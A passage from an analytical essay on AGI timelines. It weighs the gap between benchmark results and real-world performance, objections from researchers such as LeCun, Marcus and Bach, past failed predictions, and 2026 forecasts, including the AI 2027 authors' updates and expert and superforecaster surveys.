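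The twelve-minute figure seems to conflict with OpenAI's 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. Both can be true if success rates fall very slowly as tasks get longer. In that case, agents complete nearly half of the long tasks but also fail a fair number of short ones, for reasons that have little to do with length. A request may be ambiguous, or the agent may lack a fact that everyone in the office knows. Benchmark designers deliberately remove such problems because a task with an unclear answer is hard to score.

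Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap, since the long horizons are other people's conversions, not METR's measurements. Naam also says some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which even a human expert might not manage. Naam also acknowledges that Anthropic, which has published much less about its internal work, could be far ahead. But even removing nine tenths of the gap would leave real horizons at about a third of the converted ones.

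In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. For example, a hospital that gets a better diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

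Slow institutions would delay AGI under OpenAI's charter, because a system must do economically valuable work to outperform people at it. They would not delay it under a definition based on mental abilities, because a system could have those abilities even if nobody used them. The chasm matters under either definition. In the shop and café experiments and in Epoch's trial on its own research tasks, models did far worse than their benchmark scores would suggest, which supports the idea of a chasm. On present evidence, the third premise is therefore the weakest of the four.

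### Whether an essential ability is missing

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. Earlier programs had a fixed list of uses, but anyone can ask a language model for something new in plain words. They compared the models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that was the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers improved on it without being more general. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. He added that models can now use other software for tasks they do poorly.

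On this view, an announcement in September 2026 was three years late. The ENIAC comparison works well for range of topics but is less convincing for range of abilities. ENIAC could in principle carry out any computation that fitted in its memory, while the models of 2023 could not form a lasting memory, however they were prompted.

Goertzel identifies continual learning as one of the gaps in today's models. Their weights stay fixed after training, so a model used in an office for six months retains only what is in its notes from that time. A person would also have learned which colleague exaggerates and which client needs a phone call, often without being able to write it down. Astra's notes were enough for a game of six or more levels. It is unknown whether notes can replace learning over a year, and the agent that ran the Stockholm café lost track of its orders within weeks.

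Goertzel also finds that Astra lacks a creative spark. In his own use, it has done only things he could have done himself, though it did them faster. This objection is limited, because a system that could do everything he can, but faster, would meet most definitions of AGI. His evidence also covers only the tasks he gave it. In mathematics, the proofs of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence, and they count against his view.

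Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less. Current models have read far more. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 150,000 times as much text. If intelligence is the ability to learn from little data, as Chollet defines it, this is a serious failing. But a model needs that much data only once, for training. ARC Prize found that, after training, Astra usually worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people took. Bach's objection is therefore a strong criticism of how developers make these systems, but a weaker one of what the finished systems can do. It matters most in fields where data on that scale don't exist, such as handling objects.

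LeCun's objection is similar. He thinks that predicting text is the wrong foundation, because text leaves out most of what a toddler learns by watching and touching things. He wants systems that learn from video to predict the general consequences of actions, without predicting every visual detail, and that plan by searching through those predictions. Language models have done better at planning than he expected, but mostly in settings that text can describe completely. None of Astra's results is evidence that it could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. How much this matters depends on the definition of general intelligence, since many definitions exclude physical work.

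Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the model a genuine advance and feels "extraordinarily" vindicated because it builds symbolic models of the games it plays. He expects it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work. He thinks the key question is how robust its symbolic modelling is.

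Astra's notes support Marcus's claim that symbols are useful. They give less support to the claim that developers must build the symbols in, because Astra developed its shorthand without being taught one. If a trained network can write its own rules when it needs them, the architecture may matter less than both LeCun and Marcus have thought. That would leave continual learning and skill in the physical world as the clearest gaps. Neither looks impossible to close, but no one can predict when that will happen from trends in software tasks.

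### Failed predictions on both sides

In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however large, would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by Marcus, came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Kambhampati based his case that language models couldn't plan on block puzzles that they now solve.

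Premature claims about AI go back decades. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person in 2025, and within two years at most. An OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

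The sceptics usually named one task and said that models could never do it, and a model then did it. The enthusiasts predicted that machines would do everything, but there were always tasks they still couldn't do. These are a few well-known cases and not a fair sample, but they suggest caution about claims that models will never do a particular task or will soon do every task.

Forecasters who give numbers have also erred in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided that this was much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, although the comparison is rough because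 the new tasks are harder.

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Two of its writers graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). By early 2026 the quantities it forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July at about 75%.

### Forecasts and the milestones behind them

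Most surveys cover different questions, so their dates can't be compared without checking the wording. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Voss reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question didn't cover when AGI might arrive, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect it by 2030 from a new method. The survey also came before most of the gains from reasoning models, which not everyone would count as scaling.

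The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI might beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The date depends on the hardest occupation, because a system that passed in 299 out of 300 occupations would not have reached the milestone. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra and the autumn's results in mathematics.

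In 2024, before any reasoning model had done well on his puzzles, Chollet said that the industry's focus on language models, for which he blamed OpenAI, had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. This is his most quoted remark, and Voss found it circulating widely in October 2026. Chollet's foundation recently made a milder statement, calling Astra "meaningful progress towards generalisation".

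Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has changed his forecasts several times. Voss reports that he moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026, but calls the 2034 milestone AGI in one place and superintelligence in another. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers'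 work.

METR's study of Anthropic then changed the forecasters' minds again. The title of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) states that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kokotajlo and the other forecasters expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will "likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters each put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

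The group calculates that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. The group takes this surprise as a sign that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. The low end of METR's range is a total speed-up of 1.1 times, and if 80% of that came from AI, the figure would be 1.08 instead of 1.7. However, not all of the group's other methods depend on METR. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.

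| Who, and when | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | A model handles many tasks it was not trained for | Already reached |
| Brockman, September 2026 | None stated | About now |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best people without AI | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
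| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |

The 2023 and 2027 dates differ only because they refer to different milestones. Agüera y Arcas could accept Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher without changing his own views. A sceptic could agree that language models are general in Agüera y Arcas's sense and still expect it to take decades before the last occupation is automated.

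Differences in definition account for much less of the gap between 2028 and 2050. Automating all white-collar work and beating strong professionals in every non-physical occupation are nearly the same achievement, so the forecasters disagree by about 20 years on when it will happen. Lifland and colleagues put their two milestones close together because they expect automated researchers to develop the remaining abilities quickly. That could happen if today's models mostly need better algorithms to match a good lawyer or manager, since an AI can test algorithms on a computer at any hour. It would take much longer if models have to learn those jobs from real cases that take months or years to produce results, because a faster researcher can't make a lawsuit or a product launch finish sooner.
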